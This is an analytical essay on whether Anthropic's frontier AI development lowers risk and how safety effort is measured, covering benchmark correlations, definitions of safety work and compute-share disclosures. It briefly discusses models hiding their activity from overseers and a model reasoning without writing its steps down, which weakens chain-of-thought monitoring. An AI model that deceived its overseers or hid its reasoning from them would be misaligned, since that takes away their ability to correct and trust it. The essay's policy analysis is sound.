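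Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thinks it needs frontier models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from them. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the current period, subject to safety constraints. He thought that one botched training run or missed breakthrough could take away most of Anthropic's chance to contribute. If he is right, safety work depends on capabilities work, and a company can defend almost any training run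 as necessary for safety.

How much a careful developer can achieve depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic distinguished three cases in 2023. If existing methods are nearly enough, catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds the technology, so a careful developer adds little. If the problem is unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and warn others. The case for building is strongest in the middle case, where catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic said it did not know which case was true, and that the worst might look like the best until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should act as if the problem might be unsolvable until it had enough evidence otherwise.

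### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one company can make a whole industry safer through what he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice that attracts staff, customers or good press. Rivals that keep losing recruits or contracts then copy it, and once most of them have done so, the practice becomes the industry's standard. Amodei says he does not mean a sprint to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company that leads also speeds up the field.

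Published safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when 16 companies promised in Seoul to write one. The order fits Amodei's account, but the cause is less clear, because the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. *Two Anthropics*, a post on Philipp Dubach's blog, notes that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks are so similar. Frameworks were also easy to copy, because each company wrote its own rules. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a more hostile critique, still says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' practices.

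Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control has spread much less. In October 2025 Anthropic said that it was the only frontier developer with such a restriction and that it was giving up significant short-term revenue. A year later, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei still offered the policy as evidence for his strategy. The race to the top depends on market forces, which work against it here because a rival that copies the policy loses customers, while other rivals can serve the customers Anthropic turned away.

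Restraint can also fail to spread because nobody sees it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A model unknown to outsiders cannot attract recruits or customers, so Amodei's process could hardly begin.

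Rivals sometimes disagree about whether to hold a model back. Amodei credits Anthropic with holding back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for four months. Brockman told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict such models deprives defenders of a great deal of time they could have spent fixing their systems.

Practices therefore seem to spread when they are visible, require little sacrifice and have rivals' agreement. The measures that would matter most against existential risk, such as waiting a year before training a more capable model, require a large sacrifice. Embedded evaluators are a test of whether practices between these extremes can spread. By the end of November, a White House accord had called for steps like Anthropic's across the industry. Karpf doubts that the voluntary version will work, because Amodei modeled the idea on bank supervisors, whose power over banks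 comes only from the law.

### Objections to the four premises

Every company that builds AI because it believes AI is inevitable makes that outcome more likely, by training researchers, attracting investors and giving rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders had already done much of this at OpenAI. Several of them worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, and their team led the training of GPT-3. In their defence, others could have made the same discovery, and a company that joins a crowded race speeds it up less than one that starts it, though this second argument defends the founding of Anthropic in 2021 better than it defends the work on GPT-3.

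Whether the technology is inevitable also depends partly on governments, which the companies can influence. Nate Soares argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that a developer that chooses to build superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made a similar criticism in January 2026. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to start with transparency laws, although California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass one. Amodei partly answered this criticism in November by proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

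By June 2026 Anthropic had made any pause conditional on its rivals pausing too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. This condition follows from the premise that a less careful developer would take the lead if Anthropic paused alone, though critics may see it as an excuse.

The argument that a careful developer lowers the risk holds only if the developer can stay careful. Amodei has described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026). According to Mills, Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the frontier developers will have to outpace competitors to profit from it. This pressure can favor less cautious companies even if no executive is greedy. A developer that waits longer before each release earns less and can afford fewer chips, so over time the companies left at the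 frontier are the ones that waited least.

Anthropic looks like a counterexample. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July its models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks, and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI. Either the market rewards caution, or Anthropic has not yet needed more caution than the market will support. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research. He expects that lead to be less than a month. The following day, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run, so the company will sometimes give up more time than that. But six weeks is still short for a problem that its own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for solving.

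Every competitor can argue that someone worse would build the technology if it didn't. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted a safer company than OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI because he trusted neither Google nor OpenAI. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, and the leaders of each have strong motives to believe it is theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" in the belief that no rival would act as responsibly. The argument may still be true of one company, but outsiders have to judge that by comparing what the companies spend and do, because all of them can make the argument with equal conviction.

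Not every safety researcher needs to work for a frontier developer, which also weakens the claim that safety research requires leading the field. Amodei himself notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Embedded evaluators could study frontier models without building any, although they could not decide what a company trains, and the company could withdraw their access unless a law prevented it. Owning the model is therefore a real advantage, particularly for research that involves training new models.

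*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Anthropic's early promise to allow for the worst case with its leaders' later optimism about controlling AI. Without a test for when to stop, a developer that set out to learn whether AI can be controlled in time could keep building after the answer turned out to be no.

### When entry lowers the total risk

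Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary developer builds it, and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If a careful developer enters the field with a one-in-four chance of getting there first, and its entry changes nothing else, the total risk falls from 20% to 17.5% (a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 20%).

But entry also makes the technology arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Suppose each lost year raises every developer's risk by a tenth of its original level. If entry takes away one year, the total risk is 17.5% × 1.1, or about 19.3%, and entry is still worthwhile, though small changes to the assumptions would reverse that result.

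| Invented case | Years lost | Total risk without entry | Total risk with entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1 | 20% | 19.3% |
| Entry speeds up the race more | 2 | 20% | 21.0% |
| The same, but rivals copy practices that cut their own risk by a tenth | 2 | 20% | 19.2% |
| The entrant's own risk is 15% instead of 10% | 1 | 20% | 20.6% |
| Each lost year adds a quarter to the risk instead of a tenth | 1 | 20% | 21.9% |

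In general, entry lowers the total risk when (1 + gd) × (1 − pc − (1 − p)s) is less than 1. Here d is the number of years by which entry brings the date forward, and g is the share by which each of those years raises the risk. p is the entrant's chance of being first, c is the share by which its own risk is lower than an ordinary developer's, and s is the share by which its example lowers its rivals' risk. Under the starting assumptions, entry raises the total risk if it brings the date forward by more than about 1.4 years.

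Amodei's case for pacing implies that g, the value of time, is large. This is awkward for him because the larger g is, the more harm a company does if it speeds up the race. He can reply that losing a year in 2021, before there were capable models to study, did much less harm. That reply helps to justify founding Anthropic, but not leading the race in 2026.

The example also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so a careful entrant can take a careless rival's place. If every developer's system is a separate danger, the entrant adds to the risk. Four developers with independent 5% chances of catastrophe create a total risk of 18.5%, and a fifth with a 2.5% chance raises it to 20.6%. The entrant can then reduce the total risk only by making the other developers safer or slower.

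Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who sincerely fear AI can disagree about whether to build it. Someone who keeps building may therefore still believe the risk is large, but building doesn't prove that they do, because a person who thought the danger was imaginary would have the same commercial reasons to build.

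## Which work counts as safety and which as capabilities

A developer can raise the share of its staff it counts as working on safety without changing anyone's work. If it reclassifies thirty people who reduce errors in its chatbot's answers from product to safety, the share goes up, and the company may sincerely think they belong there. Outsiders need to know what each developer counts as safety before they can compare what developers spend on it.

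Regulators have not settled which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies still partly define frontier safety by their own criteria, and that their definitions are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make each company's choices visible without prescribing them.

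Even honest companies would have trouble separating safety research from capabilities research. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, most research will probably turn out to be a mixture of the two.

### Purpose, team and effect

Under the purpose test, work counts as safety if people do it to prevent serious harm. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three kinds of such work: making new levels of ability safe, tracking how much risk they bring, and holding development back when safety requires it. Restraint hardly registers in a safety share, because deciding not to train a model uses no chips.

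Work is hard to classify by its purpose because purposes are private and often mixed. An engineer who stops an AI agent from deleting files without permission may want to prevent runaway AI, protect the customer's files, or win the next contract.

The team test counts whatever safety teams do as safety work. An auditor can apply it with an organisation chart, but it misclassifies work in both directions. It misses the product engineer who blocks questions about nerve agents, and it includes research that has little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls this second problem "safety by association", in which people tend to accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, even if the same paper under other names would pass for ordinary capabilities work. In OpenAI's early years, for example, Dario Amodei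 and other safety researchers helped train a series of increasingly large language models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and his team went on to work out the scaling laws. The team test would count much of this as safety work, although few projects have done more to advance AI capabilities.

The effect test classifies work by what it does to models' abilities, regardless of the researchers' motives or job titles. That makes it harder to game, but somebody has to predict the effect, and research can prove useful years later in a product the researchers never considered.

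Definitions also differ in how strict they are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capabilities if it improves ability at all, even when it also improves safety. Ren and colleagues prefer a relative standard, under which safety research should improve safety more than general progress would have anyway. A method that makes a model slightly more useful and much easier to supervise would be capabilities work under the first standard and safety work under the second. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post written partly to interest capabilities researchers in alignment, says that multiple past and present lines of research have advanced both capabilities and alignment.

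### An attempt to measure the effect

Ren and colleagues tried to distinguish safety work from capabilities work by measurement rather than by arguing about its effects. Most of them were at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. They worried that a company could train a larger model, report a higher score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

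To find out which benchmarks allowed it, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how well the models' ranking on it agreed with their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

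| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising superhuman AI | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
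| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores on the study's safety benchmarks always mean safer models. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least that closely. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem of closely tracking general ability.

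The researchers could not have predicted the results from the benchmarks' names. For example, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error are both common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right.

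TruthfulQA scores tend to rise as models become more capable, so a better score is poor evidence that a company made any special effort on safety. Effort to keep models from helping with weapons is easier to recognise, because more capable models by default know more that an attacker could use.

But estimating the share of effort that goes to safety requires classifying projects, and the study classifies only benchmarks. A researcher might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, and a correlation across 26 different models would not reveal this. A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures anything important, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

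The models are also very old by now, and Ren and colleagues advised repeating the measurements as training methods changed. More recent work at Anthropic suggests that safety properties still move in both directions as models improve. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of detecting misuse that gets better as the models do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the opposite trend for the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so overseers may have less to read. Neither paper repeats the 2024 study, but together they count against any general rule that safety always improves or always declines as models become more capable.

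### Seven hard cases

The table applies the three tests to seven kinds of work whose status people dispute. The last column separates existential risk from ordinary product harm, meaning serious harm to users or bystanders that does not threaten humanity's future.

| Work | Purpose | Usual team | Effect on ability | Harm it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Mixed | Model training | Large gain | Both |
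| Interpretability | Safety | Safety | Small so far | Existential |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | Safety | Indirect gain | Existential |
| Safeguard classifiers | Safety and sales | Safety or product | None | Both |
| Reducing false statements | Mostly quality | Model training | Gain | Mostly product |
| Cybersecurity | Mixed | Security | None or large, depending on the work | Both |
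| Child safety and mental health | Safety | Safety or product | None | Product |

Training from human feedback began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, wanted to teach a system goals that nobody could easily write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. They then trained a second model to predict the answers, and rewarded the robot for behaviour that this model rated highly. The same idea later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and the stage of training that grew out of it now serves many purposes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Computing time could be divided by type of exercise,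 but training a model to be helpful would still count as both safety and capabilities work.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the easiest of the seven to classify. Its main purpose at the large developers is safety, safety researchers do most of it, and it has not yet made models much more capable. Anthropic's team long wanted to explain neural networks completely, but Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its cause. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The change makes the safety purpose more obvious, but a team that finds out why a model misbehaves may also find out why it fails at its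 job, which customers would pay to have fixed.

Companies test for dangerous abilities so that they know when to act. Many have made what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy calls "if-then commitments", promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training, if a model crosses a threshold. A company can't reliably keep such a promise without a test that detects the crossing. But a good test of whether a model can automate AI research also measures progress towards that goal, which capabilities teams want to know. The strictest effect test could therefore exclude this work from safety, even though a safety framework depends on it.

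Safeguard classifiers don't make a model more capable, but they often let a company sell a model it would otherwise have to restrict. The compute they use depends largely on how many customers the company has, so a company that doubles its traffic may double this part of its safety spending without becoming more concerned about safety.

More efficient safety work distorts the figure in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues have Claude check each conversation for misuse right after it answers. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few words. If a company replaced an expensive monitor with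 one like this, its safety share would fall even if the public were just as well protected.

Reducing false statements is mostly work on product quality. A lawyer who gets an invented precedent from a chatbot is harmed, but the developer would want to fix the problem even if nobody worried about extinction. The exception is dishonesty, where a model states something that conflicts with its own internal information. A model that hides what it is doing from its overseers could contribute to a loss of control, and making it more knowledgeable would not help. A company that reports its work on "truthfulness" as safety should therefore say whether it means accuracy or honesty.

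Cybersecurity includes at least two kinds of work with different effects. The first is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that thieves can't run the model without its safeguards. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how safety frameworks tie this protection to test results, so that a more dangerous model requires stronger security. Painter directs policy at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Protecting weights bears on existential risk, but a company with no interest in that risk would still do it, because the weights are its most valuable trade secret. The second is training a model to find software flaws so that defenders can repair them. This may be safety work in purpose, but it is plainly capabilities work in effect, because the same skill helps attackers.

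Measures to protect children and people in mental distress count as safety work under both the purpose test and the effect test. They may save lives, and they do not make models more capable. But a company could do this work very well without changing the chance of human extinction. An estimate of how seriously a company takes existential risk should therefore leave this work out or report it separately.

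### Definitions that companies have a reason to evade

So far, the danger of unclear labels has been confusion or flattering publicity. If a law limited how much compute a company could use for capabilities, the company would have a financial incentive to label as much of its compute as possible as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) wrote a definition for that situation in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*

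Under one proposal, a definition of capabilities work must meet three requirements. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress. The restriction must still do so if companies rearrange or redescribe their work to escape it. And reasonable experts must largely agree on how the definition applies to a given activity, even if they disagree about how much that activity contributes to AI progress.

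Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield instead allow exemptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and they think outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The word "narrow" matters because a company can describe almost any improvement to a model as making it safer or making a better product. If auditors found even these exemptions too hard to police, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both.

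In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt capabilities work, because the second mistake is worse. If auditors wrongly classify a safety experiment as capabilities, the company has to fit it under the limit or do without it. But if they wrongly exempt a type of capabilities work, companies can move more and more of their research into the exempt category until the limit no longer slows anything.

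That is a sensible preference for a regulator but a harsh one for judging sincerity. If a developer spends heavily on training methods that make its models both safer and more useful, this definition could count much of that effort as capabilities, and the developer would look no better than a rival that ignored safety. The result is better read as a minimum for safety effort than as an estimate of it. The definition also treats activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for a limit on chips but doesn't help in counting staff, since a dozen theorists with laptops could be among a company's most important safety researchers.

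Any such scheme also needs someone to check the labels. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outside auditors should verify how much compute goes to capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. For now, companies classify their own compute, as Anthropic did for the snapshot it published in 2026.

The AI Futures Project suggests a way to avoid most of the sorting. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Companies would have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because they would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to their competitors. But a company might keep its best models and methods out of the published experiments to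 avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems that matter. Some of the safety research would also still advance capabilities. Nobody has measured how much, but the group's projections assume that a 25% safety allocation would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, so about a fifth of the safety compute would in effect serve both purposes.

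### A laboratory of 100 researchers

An invented laboratory shows how much the definition can matter. It employs 100 researchers, each of whom works on one thing.

The strict definition counts only research that is meant to reduce existential risk and does little or nothing to make models more capable. Every doubtful case counts as capabilities. The middle definition counts work whose main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, including one caused by misuse, even if the work also helps the company improve or sell its models. The broad definition adds anything that makes models less harmful or more reliable for users.

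| Work | Researchers | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models and new training methods | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training from human feedback | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Reducing false statements | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Child safety and mental health | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
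| Interpretability | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Detecting and containing misaligned models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Safety share of researchers** | **100** | **8%** | **19%** | **41%** |

The broad share is five times the strict one, and a spokesperson could truthfully quote either. The largest source of the difference is training from human feedback, whose 12 researchers outnumber everyone who counts under the strict definition. If the laboratory decided that half of their work was about preventing catastrophe, its middle share would rise from 19% to 25%, but outsiders would have no obvious way to show that the right fraction was a quarter or three quarters instead of half.

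A company can improve under the broad definition while getting worse under the strict one. Suppose the laboratory hires 20 more people to protect children and distressed users, and changes nothing else. Its broad share rises from 41% to about 51%, so it can announce that most of its researchers now work on safety. Its strict share falls from 8% to just under 7%, because the same eight people are now part of a staff of 120. A rival with 100 researchers and a strict share of 15% would look careless next to that announcement, even though it would have almost twice as many people working directly on existential risk.

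## Computing power and money

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It published the figure that September, a few days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. No other frontier developer seems to have released a comparable figure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the company's reasons for measuring compute. AI research depends on compute, so how a developer divides it shows where its effort is going. Compute is also easier for outsiders to verify than most other inputs, such as ideas, because data centers show up in contracts and on electricity bills.

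### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic counted work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, and it left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. The company therefore calls the 6% figure conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is fair as far as these two choices go. For example, if a further 10% of R&D compute went to training methods that make models both safer and more useful, counting that work as safety would give 16%.

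Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute is a poor measure of effort. Suppose a safety researcher uses a third as many chips as a capabilities researcher. Then 16 of every 100 researchers could work on safety and use only 6% of the compute. But the share would also be 6% if the safety researchers had asked for three times as many chips and their managers had refused.

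One week is also too short a sample to show whether the share is rising or falling. A large training run can occupy much of a company's computing power for weeks, and safety testing is concentrated before a release. If a company normally uses 6 of every 100 units of R&D compute for safety and then starts a training run that adds 50 units, its safety share drops to 4%, even though its safety researchers have as much compute as before. OpenAI cut the allocation to its Astra-class models by more than half within a week in August, so the division of compute can change quickly. Anthropic probably didn't choose its week to look good, since a 6% share is unlikely to impress the public.

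Press reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of Anthropic's R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of the company's research overall. The 6% figure is the same on both readings. Neither outlet quotes Anthropic's own sentence, but the first reading is more likely, because Anthropic discussed two possible rules for pacing, one that reserves compute for safety and one that limits the share available to AI research agents. On that reading, 6% and 12% are the current values of the two shares those rules would control.

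Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree on pacing, which implies that competition influences the current ones. It calls the measurements prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much the public might learn from such checks. METR had unusually good access, but it was studying how much AI speeds up research at the company, not the safety share. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the removals.

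If outside evaluators check the 6% figure on similar terms, readers may learn whether the evaluators accept it but not which projects the company counted as safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety, but people who worked on safety there have said they did not get the chips they needed. On 5 July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

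The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though people often remember it as a fifth of all the company's compute. By OpenAI's figures, its compute, measured by electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, or roughly nine times over two years. A fifth of the July 2023 amount would have been at most about 2.2% of the 2025 total (20% divided by 9). The share would be higher if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Either way, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the safety share of its compute shrank every year.

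In May 2024, as OpenAI was closing the Superalignment team, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. According to its sources, the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had also not settled whether the figure meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year adding up to 20%. The sources were anonymous, and people whose team has just lost a dispute may give an unfavorable account of it. But Leike, who resigned that month, wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but not any particular percentage.

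Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it, but he did not mention the 20%. In July a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the promise. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. He added that the company had always meant this to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. Altman repeated the point publicly.

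Kwon was partly right. The 2023 announcement called Superalignment the company's main research bet on the problem but said that many teams would contribute. But the purpose was to align superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include a filter for violent pictures. His version also dropped the words "to date", which, taken literally, makes it a far bigger promise than the original. About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, so 20% of all its compute would have been about 40% of its R&D compute, almost seven times Anthropic's share. A company could reach that figure only by transforming its research or by counting much of its product work as safety.

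OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has delivered under either version of the pledge. The original four-year period ends in July 2027. The company probably has the data, since it published the changes in its allocation to Astra to a tenth of a percentage point. It has probably stayed silent because the pledge specified no method of calculation, so it has never had to say whether it is keeping its promise. The pledge was weak evidence of commitment from the start, because it earned OpenAI good publicity in 2023 while outsiders had no agreed test for whether the company had kept it.

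### What the other developers publish

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to publish the share of their compute that goes to safety. Without those figures, the companies cannot be ranked by this measure. The lack of figures is not evidence that the share is zero, or even that it is lower than Anthropic's.

Outsiders do not know Google DeepMind's total computing power either. Epoch AI estimates it at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The range is wide because Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products, and Epoch AI is unsure of the proportions. If a Google employee revealed that the laboratory's safety research used the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, that could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3% of the laboratory's computing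 power.

Two of the Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed more about their spending than most when they prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI sorts their spending, along with Anthropic's, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Anthropic's figures came from press reports about its projections for 2025, and Epoch AI could not separate out its staff costs.

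### A scheme for public accounts of compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a proposal to replace occasional estimates like Anthropic's with regular audited accounts. They designed it to check whether companies were keeping to an agreed slowdown, but the accounts would also show what share of resources goes to safety.

First, each company would log every job on its chips in a database, including the chip-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the log would also record the person responsible, the code and the data, and link the job to any AI agent that started it and any agents it started. Agents now launch much of the research themselves, so without these links an auditor might see only the last step and not know what it was for. For a customer's request, the log would record the account, the model and whether the conversation later became training data.

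The company would then add up the chip-hours, converting them to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent because new chips do far more work per hour than old ones. AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. Anything that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities, as in Anthropic's count. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

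The third step is for the company to publish the split, its method and an estimate of the error, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish this in a document that carries a penalty for false statements. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect that chief executives and boards would check the numbers more carefully if they could be punished for errors.

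Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

The random sample makes large-scale mislabelling risky. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would fall to about 45%. Both figures optimistically assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description. An experiment described as "making agents more reliable under supervision", for example, could belong in either category.

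Dean and Larsen concede that executives could lie, and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. They worry more that a developer could, without an explicit lie, classify capabilities work as something else or move it to compute outside the company's accounts. Such compute is plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half. For example, a developer could buy training data from a supplier that runs the experiments on its own chips, and leave those experiments out of its own logs.

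Privacy agreements are another weak point. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would include the volume of their traffic but not its content. If the developer ran its own research through such an account, an auditor would have little to examine.

Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand companies that were trying hard to evade a slowdown. They think additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is precise enough to verify a slowdown. In their example, an agreement on pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and an error of 6 points could not hide a failure to make that cut. The same error is too large for measuring safety work, which might take up only 4% of the total. An auditor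 could certify that a company had slowed down without being able to tell whether it did twice as much safety research as a rival.

### The same effort as a share of different totals

Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not slowed down is useful for converting between totals, though they made up the numbers for illustration. The company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 19% for serving customers, and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customer conversations that the company later trains on. This counts as capabilities work and brings that total to 66%.

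If all the other R&D is safety research, the company can describe its safety effort in at least five ways.

| What counts as safety | Total | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | R&D compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research | All compute in use | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Safety research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8.0% |
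| Safety research and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The first row is very close to Anthropic's 6%, but that doesn't show that the rest of the example describes Anthropic, because many different splits produce the same ratio. It is also generous to assume that all the other R&D is safety research. Dean and Larsen define other R&D as research with minimal effect on capabilities, which might include work on a better layout for a company's app.

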